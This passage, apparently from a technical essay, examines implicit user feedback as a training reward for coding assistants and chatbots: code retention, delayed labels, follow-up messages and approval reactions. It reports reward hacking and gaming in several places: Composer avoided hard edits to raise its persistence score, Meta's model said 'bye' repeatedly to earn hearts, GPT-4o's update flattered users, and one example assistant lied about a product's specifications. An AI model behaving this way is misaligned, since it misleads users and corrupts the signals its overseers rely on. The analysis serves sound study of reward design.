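Retention needs a horizon, *h*, and a rule for deciding whether the text is still there. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, used two rules for GitHub Copilot:

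- **Exact:** the accepted text is unchanged *h* seconds after acceptance.
- **Approximate:** the edit distance between the accepted text and what is there after *h* seconds is below 33%.

They checked at four horizons. These are the average shares of accepted suggestions that users had kept:

| Rule | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64% | 56% | 51% | 46% |
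| Approximate | 86% | 80% | 77% | 76% |

By the exact rule, users had changed 54% of suggestions after ten minutes, and two thirds of those changes came in the first 30 seconds. Measured retention depends more on the rule than on the horizon. Extending the horizon from 30 seconds to ten minutes lowers exact retention by 18 points, while switching from the approximate rule to the exact one at ten minutes lowers retention by 30 points.

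The approximate rule relies on edit distance, which ignores what the code does. If a programmer accepts `sum(prices)` and changes it to `max(prices)`, she has replaced three of 11 characters, or 27%, so the suggestion counts as kept even though the code now computes something else. If she instead renames the variable to get `sum(amounts)`, the edit distance is six characters, more than half the text, so the suggestion counts as lost even though it was right.

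The product also has to find the text again. If the programmer adds a line at the top of the file, everything below moves down, and a product that checks only the old line number will record a deletion. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the same 854,139 lines of code in different ways. Changing how they tracked and counted the lines switched their estimate for the AI agent Devin from its code being changed later than human code to being changed sooner, although few of these differences were statistically significant.

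There is no standard period. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals, but don't give the intervals. In a Cursor talk about the company's usage data, the speaker counted accepted lines still present after 60 minutes but conceded that the right duration was debatable.

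### When acceptance and retention disagree

Suppose users accept suggestion A 40% of the time and keep half of what they accept. They accept suggestion B 30% of the time and keep 90%. A is accepted more often, but B is more likely to result in text that users keep, with 27% of displays doing so (0.3 × 0.9) compared with 20% for A (0.4 × 0.5).

A team could combine the two measures, giving acceptance a weight *w* and retention the rest:

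- **A:** 0.40w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.20w
- **B:** 0.30w + 0.27(1 − w) = 0.27 + 0.03w

A scores higher when 0.17w exceeds 0.07, which means acceptance carries more than 41% of the weight. An equal split therefore trains the model toward the suggestion that users delete half the time.

The choice also affects whether the model shows a suggestion at all. With a reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 otherwise, A averages 0.15 and B averages 0.05, so showing either is better than showing nothing. If only kept text earns the 0.75, A averages −0.05 and B averages 0.02, so the model should show B and withhold A.

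This second rule treats a suggestion that a programmer accepts and then deletes like one she never accepted. Deleted text may deserve a larger penalty because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, a wrong completion takes time both to review and to remove. With a penalty of −0.5 for deleted text, A's average falls to −0.10 while B's stays just above zero. But Ziegler and colleagues also argue that a template worth tinkering with may help more than a correct but obvious line, and a programmer who reworks a template may leave little of the original. The penalty should therefore depend on whether she removed the suggestion and started again or built on it.

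### Labels that arrive late

If accepted text must survive an hour to count as kept, text accepted ten minutes ago and still in place can't be judged yet. Suppose a team trains on the last two hours of data, with 100 acceptances in each hour, and 80% of accepted suggestions survive the full hour. Of the suggestions accepted in the first hour, users kept 80 and deleted 20. Of those accepted in the second, users have deleted 10 so far, and the other 90 are too recent to judge.

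| Treatment of recent text | Measured retention |
|---|---|
| Count the 90 as failures | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Count the 90 as successes | 170 / 200 = 85% |
| Drop the 90 but keep the 10 deletions | 80 / 110 = 73% |
| Drop all 100 acceptances from the second hour | 80 / 100 = 80% |

Only the last treatment gives the right answer. Counting unchecked text as a failure does the most harm when the model has just changed. If the company released a new version at the start of the second hour, the old version would score 80% and the new one 0%, even if they were identical. The third treatment has the same fault, because the only labels available for the new version are its failures. A team that drops unfinished examples has to choose which ones to drop by when the user accepted the text, not by whether a label has arrived.

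Advertisers met this problem earlier, because people may buy a product weeks after clicking on an advertisement. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) handled it by training two models together. One predicts whether a purchase will ever happen, and the other predicts how long it will take. A click that hasn't led to a purchase counts more heavily as a negative example the more likely it is that any purchase would have happened by now.

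The late event in advertising is a success, whereas for accepted text it is a deletion, but the same formula applies. Let *d* be the probability that the user will eventually delete the text, and suppose the delay before a deletion follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. The probability that the text is still there after time *t* is

(1 − d) + d·e^(−λt)

The first term covers text she will never delete, and the second covers text she will delete but hasn't yet. If the text is still there, the probability that she will delete it later is

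d·e^(−λt) / [(1 − d) + d·e^(−λt)]

Suppose users eventually delete half of a certain kind of suggestion, after ten minutes on average:

| Time since acceptance | Chance of a later deletion, if the text is still there |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 38% |
| 10 minutes | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |

A team that gives kept text a reward of 1 could therefore give a suggestion a reward of 0.73 after ten minutes instead of waiting. Training fits *d* and λ as functions of each example's features, making the logged deletions, their delays and the surviving text as probable as possible.

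The method works poorly when the log covers too short a period. If users eventually delete 50% of suggestions after an average of ten minutes, they delete 4.8% in the first minute. If they eventually delete 25% after an average of five minutes, they delete 4.5% in the first minute. The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart after one minute, but after 20 minutes the figures are 43% and 25%. Waiting longer therefore solves this problem, though it doesn't solve the similar problem of separating preference from propensity.

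Real delays may also not be exponential, and *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) proposes a model that doesn't assume they are. Copilot users had changed 36% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds and 54% within ten minutes. A single exponential curve through both numbers would put the share at 53% after two minutes, but the actual figure was 44%. Some changes are almost immediate and others come much later, so a model that assumes one typical delay will overestimate the chance that text unchanged after two minutes will stay that way.

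### Waiting, correcting or predicting

The simplest alternative is to wait until every label is final. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this as a trade-off between accurate labels and fresh data, and contrasts it with using a provisional label at once and adding a corrected copy of the example later.

The duplicates distort the totals predictably. Suppose users accept 100 suggestions and later delete 20. The training data contain 100 examples marked "kept" and 20 more marked "deleted", so a classifier learns a deletion rate of 20 / 120, or 17%. Dividing that rate by one minus itself gives the correct 20%. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR* (2019) compares a correction of this kind with four other loss functions, including Chapelle's and a positive-unlabelled loss. In a live test on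 Twitter's advertisements, the positive-unlabelled loss became unstable after two days.

Weights can also correct labels that are still incomplete. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) weights each example so that the labels available during training match the final ones on average. Suppose 12 of 100 accepted suggestions have been deleted so far, and 20 eventually will be. Each of the 12 deletions then counts as 20/12 = 1.67 deletions, and each of the 88 surviving suggestions counts as 80/88 = 0.91. Yasui and Fujita report better results than the existing method in both offline and live experiments. The weights depend on the fraction of deletions that have already happened, which a team has to estimate from older data.

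These corrections suit a classifier better than a policy. A team that trains a policy directly could reward a suggestion in full when the user accepts it and take the reward back if the user deletes the text. The two updates cancel only if the model has hardly changed in between. After several new versions, the second update applies to a model that might no longer write that suggestion.

A third option is to predict the late outcome from an early check. By the exact rule, 64% of accepted Copilot suggestions were intact after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes, so roughly 72% of those intact at 30 seconds were still intact at ten minutes. A product could wait 30 seconds, then give intact text a reward of 0.72 and changed text nothing. This would give the same average reward as waiting ten minutes.

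But the prediction is based on the old model's suggestions. Suppose training leads the new model to write longer functions, which users take several minutes to test. Nearly all of them might survive 30 seconds and only half might last ten minutes, but the reward would still assume that 72% do. The team needs to keep measuring ten-minute survival on a sample of suggestions and update the prediction when it no longer matches.

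### A five-hour training cycle

Cursor trains Composer, its model for agents that carry out larger coding tasks, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle like the one for Cursor's completion model, but slower. It takes about five hours to collect users' responses, update the model, test that the new version hasn't become worse and release it.

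The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, the team finds the reward noisy and needs large batches to see progress. Training on data from older versions of the model would make progress harder to see and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users.

This limits how long a retention check can last. Users currently respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, which fits inside the cycle. Even with a one-hour horizon, if Cursor collected data for two hours, it would have to wait a third hour for the last labels or discard half the batch. With a 24-hour horizon, the company could replace the model four times before the first label arrived, and with a two-week horizon, more than 60 times.

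Cursor compared a version of Composer 1.5 trained this way with the existing version in a randomised test on live users. The agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't specify baselines, margins of error or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. If the change is relative and users previously kept 60% of edits, for example, they would now keep about 61.4%.

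Two different signs of satisfaction improved together, which is encouraging, but the faster responses could explain some of the drop in complaints. If persistence was part of the reward, its rise shows mainly that the training worked as intended. Persistence also covers only the edits a model chooses to make, so a model can raise it by avoiding difficult edits, as Composer at one point learned to do.

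Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user returns to them. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Longer tasks will also make it harder to gather enough labels before the model changes. Teams can train on a short horizon and use a long one to compare model versions, since late results are still useful there.

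### What Copilot's users thought

If retention is a better measure of usefulness than acceptance, people who keep more of Copilot's code should find it more helpful. Ziegler and colleagues tested this in early 2022 by matching 2,047 users' survey answers to four weeks of their activity. They averaged each user's agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", into one score for perceived productivity.

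Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with that score, at 0.24. The researchers were surprised that retention did worse. How much worse depends on what retention is a share of:

| Retention measure | As a share of accepted suggestions | As a share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 30 seconds | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Exact, 10 minutes | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Approximate, 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.23 |
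| Approximate, 10 minutes | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The measure in the first column is almost unrelated to how productive people felt. Someone who accepts five suggestions in 100 and keeps them all has perfect retention by this measure, but Copilot has barely helped her. The second column uses the kind of retention from the example of A and B, and there approximate retention predicts how productive people felt nearly as well as acceptance does. A reward based on retention should count unaccepted suggestions too, because if it covers only accepted ones, the model can score well by showing very few suggestions.

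The correlations fall as the horizon grows, so the study gives no reason to prefer a long one. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that accepted text eventually becomes just part of the code, so that later changes have little to do with Copilot.

However, these results are of limited use for training. Even acceptance explains only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The study also compares people, whereas a reward has to compare suggestions. A programmer who enjoys using Copilot may both accept more suggestions and report feeling more productive. That doesn't show that the suggestions she accepts are better than the ones she rejects. Programmers may also feel more productive than they are. The researchers cite a small experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

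### Why code disappears and why it stays

Most changes to code that a project has accepted are not corrections. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code, some written by AI agents and some by people, from pull requests that 215 open-source projects had merged into the main version of their code. Among the later commits that changed the agents' code, 36% fixed bugs, 38% added features or made improvements, and 12% adapted the code to changes around it. The figures for human code were similar. A reward that treated every such change as a failure would often penalise the model for changes that had nothing to do with its mistakes.

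Rahman and colleagues also show how a few large contributions can dominate a retention figure. In their hypothetical example, one of 100 contributions adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. In their real data, agents' code lasted longer than human code when each contribution counted equally, but there was no statistically significant difference when each line counted equally. GitHub's evaluation measure counts retained characters, so using it as a reward would also give large contributions more weight.

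Measuring only whether accepted code survives can miss differences in how often it needs bug fixes. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 projects for about a year and found no clear difference in how quickly agents' and people's lines changed overall. But bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

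A team could follow this example and penalise only deletions that fix something, if it can recognise them. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. Bugs that take six months to appear come far too late for a model on a five-hour cycle, but they can still show whether its short-term reward was misleading.

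Text can also survive because nobody examined it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Overall, 59.4% of agent-written code reached a commit. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, the share was 65.0%, compared with 55.9% when the developer wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

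Their security results support the second explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as commits that the developer and agent wrote together. The tasks may have differed, and the vulnerability scanner can raise false alarms. Still, a model rewarded for retention would have learned more from the sessions with the less secure code.

Problems that users overlook at first may emerge later. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more changes without review, agents' code needed more maintenance later, relative to human code. An increase of ten percentage points in unreviewed merges was associated with an increase of about 6% in this relative maintenance. The result is barely statistically significant, and such projects may differ in other ways, but it suggests that early survival means less where nobody reviews the code.

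A product can consider what else the programmer did when it assigns rewards. If she deletes an entire function, that is weak evidence about the one accepted line inside it, so that line could go unscored. Replacing only that line is much stronger evidence that it was faulty. Surviving text could likewise receive a higher reward if she has since run the code or edited the lines around it than if she closed the file immediately.

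### Judging an answer after its consequences

Retention works best when the user has learned something since she accepted the text. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the value of this extra knowledge with a shopping assistant. In ordinary training from human feedback, people rate the assistant before they know how their purchase will turn out. Their rating depends on what they expect, and the assistant can influence that expectation:

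- **Foresight value:** the average benefit over the outcomes the user *believes* are likely after talking to the assistant.
- **Hindsight value:** the average benefit over the outcomes that are *actually* likely.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely tells her that one model is 8K and she buys it, 90% convinced, the value she expects at the time (the foresight value) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The value once she knows the resolution (the hindsight value) is −1. If the assistant tells the truth and she buys nothing, both values are 0. Training on foresight value therefore favors the lie over the truth, and training on hindsight value does the reverse.

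Waiting for real purchases would delay the labels again, so Liang and colleagues simulated the purchases. A language model played the customer, chose a product and learned whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback. The simulated outcome depended on the product's real features, not the assistant's claims, so the assistant had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. One had learned from immediate feedback and the other from simulated hindsight.

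| Average result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants barely differ in the first row, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no sign that one of them was misleading its customers. The test favoured hindsight, because each customer had one stated requirement and the researchers could tell her for certain whether the product met it.

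When a programmer accepts suggested code, a product can run the project's tests within seconds and reveal some errors without waiting for her to find them. Predicting whether she will still want the code next week is much harder, because that depends on plans she may not have made yet.

A reward model could instead use what the user did after receiving a suggestion. Cursor's developers were interested in this approach, according to ZenML's summary of their discussion. Such a model could compare `sum(prices)` with the file ten minutes later to estimate whether the programmer had corrected a mistake or changed her mind about what to calculate. If she never noticed the mistake, the model would have no correction to learn from.

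## How can acceptance be read in a conversation that has no accept button?

A chatbot's answer stays in the conversation whether or not it was any use, so a product can't measure whether the user kept it. It can only log what she does next, and most of those events have at least two readings:

| What the user does | If the answer was good | If the answer was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something new | It settled her first question | She gave up on that question |
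| Rephrases the request | She has changed her mind about what she wants | It missed the point |
| Regenerates the answer | She wants a second version to compare | She couldn't use the first |
| Copies some text | She is going to use it | She wants to check it elsewhere |
| Gives a thumbs-up or a heart | It was correct and useful | It was pleasant, or agreed with her |
| Leaves | She has what she needs | She has given up |

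Clear praise is rare. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Excluding opening requests, about 55% of users' messages asked for something new, 36% tried again with a correction or more detail, 7% repeated the request and 2% expressed praise. The most common kind of message, a new request, is therefore the least informative about the previous answer. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that even a message on the same subject may advance the task rather than revise the answer. For example, a user could write "Now add some tests" after receiving code that worked perfectly.

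### When the conversation ends

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot a question. After the first answer, 60 of them leave, 45 because they have what they need and 15 because they have given up. Of the 40 who write again, 10 show that the answer worked and 30 complain. The answer was good in 55 cases, but the log gives a different figure depending on how the developer treats the people who left:

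| Treatment of the 60 who left | Measured success |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 10% |
| Drop them | 25% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

A cruder rule counts any reply as a success and any departure as a failure. It gives a success rate of 40%, which is as close to the true 55% as the 70% in the table, but it mislabels 75 of the 100 answers because it rewards the 30 that drew complaints and penalises the 45 that solved the problem. A model trained on this rule would earn more reward by leaving something out so that the user has to ask again.

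Researchers who train models on follow-up messages usually leave out the final answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations and discarded 6,000 that contained only one question and one answer. This avoids guessing whether the user accepted the answer, but the model then learns nothing from answers that solved the problem at once. Similarly, a draft that the user sends unedited provides no training signal in preference training.

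A product could look for other evidence about these endings. Someone who returns an hour later with the same question probably gave up the first time. Reading behaviour helps too. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64% by adding mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze. The 59 participants were paid workers, though, and most users would probably not let a chatbot track their gaze.

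### Labelling an action from the next message

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from follow-up messages without anyone labelling them, in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. Their method, ReSpect, is based on the idea that it is easier to recognise whether someone is satisfied than to do what they asked. For example, a reader can tell from "No, try again" that an attempt failed without knowing what the task was.

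The task was a game. A person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person knew which three to five were targets and described them over several turns, and the model selected or deselected shapes. After each round of about 330 games, the training went as follows:

1. The original version of the model read each past action together with the messages around it.
2. It labelled the action positive or negative, or in another version positive, neutral or negative.
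3. The researchers retrained the playing model on the labelled actions and put the new version into the next round of games.

The labelling prompt listed "simply move on to the next stage" among the signs of positive feedback. It also included the instruction "Lean towards negative if it sounds neutral." This instruction matters most when there are only two labels, because a neutral message must then be labelled either positive or negative.

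Chen and colleagues compared the labels with people's judgements of whether the speaker was satisfied, and more than 60% matched. Most of the errors were on the cautious side. Over 90% of the actions labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral response, while about 15% of all the binary labels were negative when they should have been positive. In one of these cases, the speaker had shown her approval by moving on to the next target.

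The harm done by such mistakes depends on how training uses negative labels. The researchers compared three methods. Filtered fine-tuning imitates the positive actions and discards the rest, so a mislabeled good action is lost but not penalized. The policy-gradient version gave rewards of 1, 0 and −0.1 for positive, neutral and negative labels. Based on those rewards alone, an action becomes more likely if more than 9% of its labels are positive (0.1/1.1). KTO, which learns from unpaired examples, trains the model directly against negative actions and, in the three-label version, leaves out neutral ones.

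| Training method | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | Two | 31% | 55% | 67% | 79% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Three | 31% | 56% | 68% | 74% |
| Policy gradient | Two | 31% | 50% | 64% | 71% |
| Policy gradient | Three | 31% | 57% | 62% | 70% |
| KTO | Two | 31% | 45% | 52% | 47% |
| KTO | Three | 31% | 50% | 62% | 66% |

After three more rounds, the best system won 82% of games. The researchers put the original model back into play at the end and it won 33%, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to play with the system.

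For the first two methods, the number of labels made little difference. With about 330 games per cell, chance could explain the gap between 79% and 74%. The gap for KTO is much too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that a bias toward negative labels does harm when those labels strongly affect training. But the two-label KTO model had also begun to produce meaningless commands, and the researchers suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated retraining, so the labels may not be the main cause.

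This method also suits the game better than it would suit ordinary chat. A player who moves on to the next target has usually accepted the last selection, whereas a chatbot user who changes the subject may have given up. Players who left early weren't paid, so few would have quit without responding. Chen and colleagues left out the last action in each game, which no message followed.

### Long replies and cheerful replies

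Other signals, such as the length of a reply, don't require a model to interpret the message. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They labelled a chatbot message as good if the person replied, if the reply was long, or if another model classified the reply as positive or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label, had the chatbot write 20 candidate messages, and picked the one the classifier scored highest.

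Crowdworkers then compared these messages with BlenderBot's normal ones. The net win rate is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. A language model counted the unwanted traits.

| Signal used to choose the message | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | n/a | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
| The model's own probability | +3 | 16% | 7% | 13.5% |
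| Person replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Reply of 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 14.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 11% |
| Reply of 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Only the long-reply and joy signals beat the normal chatbot at the 5% significance level. Choosing messages that were likely to get any reply didn't improve the ratings, and it produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that the classifier favoured provocative messages, since people reply when they are annoyed. Long replies have the same weakness, because angry replies can be long too. The long-reply signal had the best win rate but also raised the share of unfriendly messages, an increase that the win rate alone would not have revealed.

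The joy signal looks safer, as it halved the share of controversial messages. But the researchers note that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day. And 8% of the messages selected with this signal asked for off-topic information, compared with 3% for the normal chatbot.

### Complaints as corrections

A complaint often describes what the user wanted, so it can be used for more than lowering a score. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use this information and got mixed results. The first difficulty was finding the feedback. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations and marked the messages that contained feedback, it found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it marked contained no feedback.

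They then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers and trained smaller models to imitate them. Here are the results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, with prompts from WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions written for the test, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
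| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what users want but haven't said, which makes its answers worse when the request is already precise.

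*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first message with the vegan recipe would suit this user but not most other people. A language model used to sort real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

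Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only that half and reached a more favourable conclusion. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model judge picked it in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Tests that rely on such a judge could therefore make useful feedback appear to have no benefit.

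The figures for real conversations are weak evidence by themselves. A revision counted as "fixed" if it did what the feedback asked, which is easier for a model that has read the feedback, and people often disagreed with the automatic verdicts (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers planted known errors in good answers. Feedback raised the share of errors corrected from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. Neither test trained a model on the revisions.

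Jin and colleagues did train on them, using DPO to make a model prefer the revised answer to the original. Its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by another language model. But training on answers rewritten without the user's feedback had already raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain. The researchers also discarded low-quality examples, including any revision that a reward model scored below the original. This filtering increased the gain from 2.5 points to 23.4 in their comparison.

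*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) deals with the vegan recipe problem by splitting each message into parts. A correction that any valid answer would need, such as fixing a wrong date, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional preference, such as wanting an analogy from cooking, trains a second component that learns when such a refinement would suit the request. An unrelated request trains neither. One message may contain all three, so a single reward for the whole message can't separate them.

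Kleine Buening and colleagues do without labels entirely. They show the model the user's follow-up, *o*, and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its earlier answer, *y*, to the conversation so far, *x*. The score for token *i* is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user objects. If the model gave a token in that sentence a probability of 0.6 before seeing the objection and 0.1 after, the token's score is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8, and training makes the token less likely. The "yes" keeps its probability and scores near zero. An entire email also scores near zero if the next message is "What is 27 × 4?", because an unrelated question hardly changes what the model would have written. A change of subject therefore needs no label, although the researchers sometimes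 saw slightly positive scores in such cases.

An eight-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 after training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, it rose to 50.7, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method also moves the model towards whatever the user pushes for, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

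Reward models can learn from the same kind of data. *WildReward* (2026) reports that models trained on real conversations, without pairs of answers compared by paid labellers, match or beat conventional reward models.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

Positive messages need to be read as carefully as complaints. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. Others are polite even when the chatbot has failed to help, as in "Thank you so much for trying, I'll look on my own."

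In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated a small model that did shopping tasks by day and trained each night on attempts chosen by a separate classifier, which read the simulated user's reactions. One version of the classifier counted polite goodbyes as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all, and treated silence and leaving as no evidence. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. They then declined, apparently because so few training examples remained.

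Even a careful reading of users' reactions can't supply information the users lack. In a second set of tasks, customers asked an agent to make changes in a database they couldn't see. The classifier read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

### When approval becomes the reward

Training a model on users' approval rewards whatever earns that approval, and agreeing with people often does. This can lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Two companies have described what happened when they added users' approval to the training reward.

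In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when users would give a message the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot. Users give it to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and varying the weight for Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

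| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reward had its intended effect, at least at the higher weight. The effect at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about +1% to +19%. The model's tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

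But the farewells were reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who was still talking. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Per million replies, the stronger version earned about 280 extra hearts and produced about 20,800 extra replies containing "bye". BlenderBot's reply signal therefore encouraged the model to prolong conversations, while Meta's Love signal encouraged it to end them, and neither signal depended on whether users got what they came for.

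OpenAI's case involved a wider range of behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back on 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours.

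The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no weights or measurements, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI says it went ahead with the release because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried the model in a small live test seemed to like it. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy, and the live test measured approval, so it couldn't detect that the model had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the users.

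### Keeping approval in check

One response is to mix approval with other rewards and limit its weight. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a risky business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is quality + λ × approval, the flattering answer wins when

λ > (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

A weight of 0.4 therefore looks safe. But if another new reward favours the flattering answer by 0.2, the limit falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so the same weight trains the model to flatter. This is one way changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together, as OpenAI thinks they did.

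Han and colleagues chose their limit by trying several weights and looking at the results. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although the share of replies with "bye" had nearly tripled. Their mixture also used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so replies scored for Love weren't also scored for helpfulness.

A stricter rule, proposed for future work, would count approval only when the helpfulness score is high. With a minimum score of 0.7 in the example, the flattering answer would earn 0.5 whatever the value of λ. The rule depends on a helpfulness score that can detect flattery, and a reward model trained on people's preferences may share some of their weakness for flattery.

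The other safeguard is a check that is kept out of the reward. OpenAI now includes tests for sycophancy in its release process, and has committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when live tests look good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice that users come to regret, but whether people return is a doubtful measure of satisfaction. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so rewarding a model when users return might favour the same cheerful style. A more direct check is to ask the model the same factual question twice, once with the user stating a mistaken belief, and see whether the answer changes.

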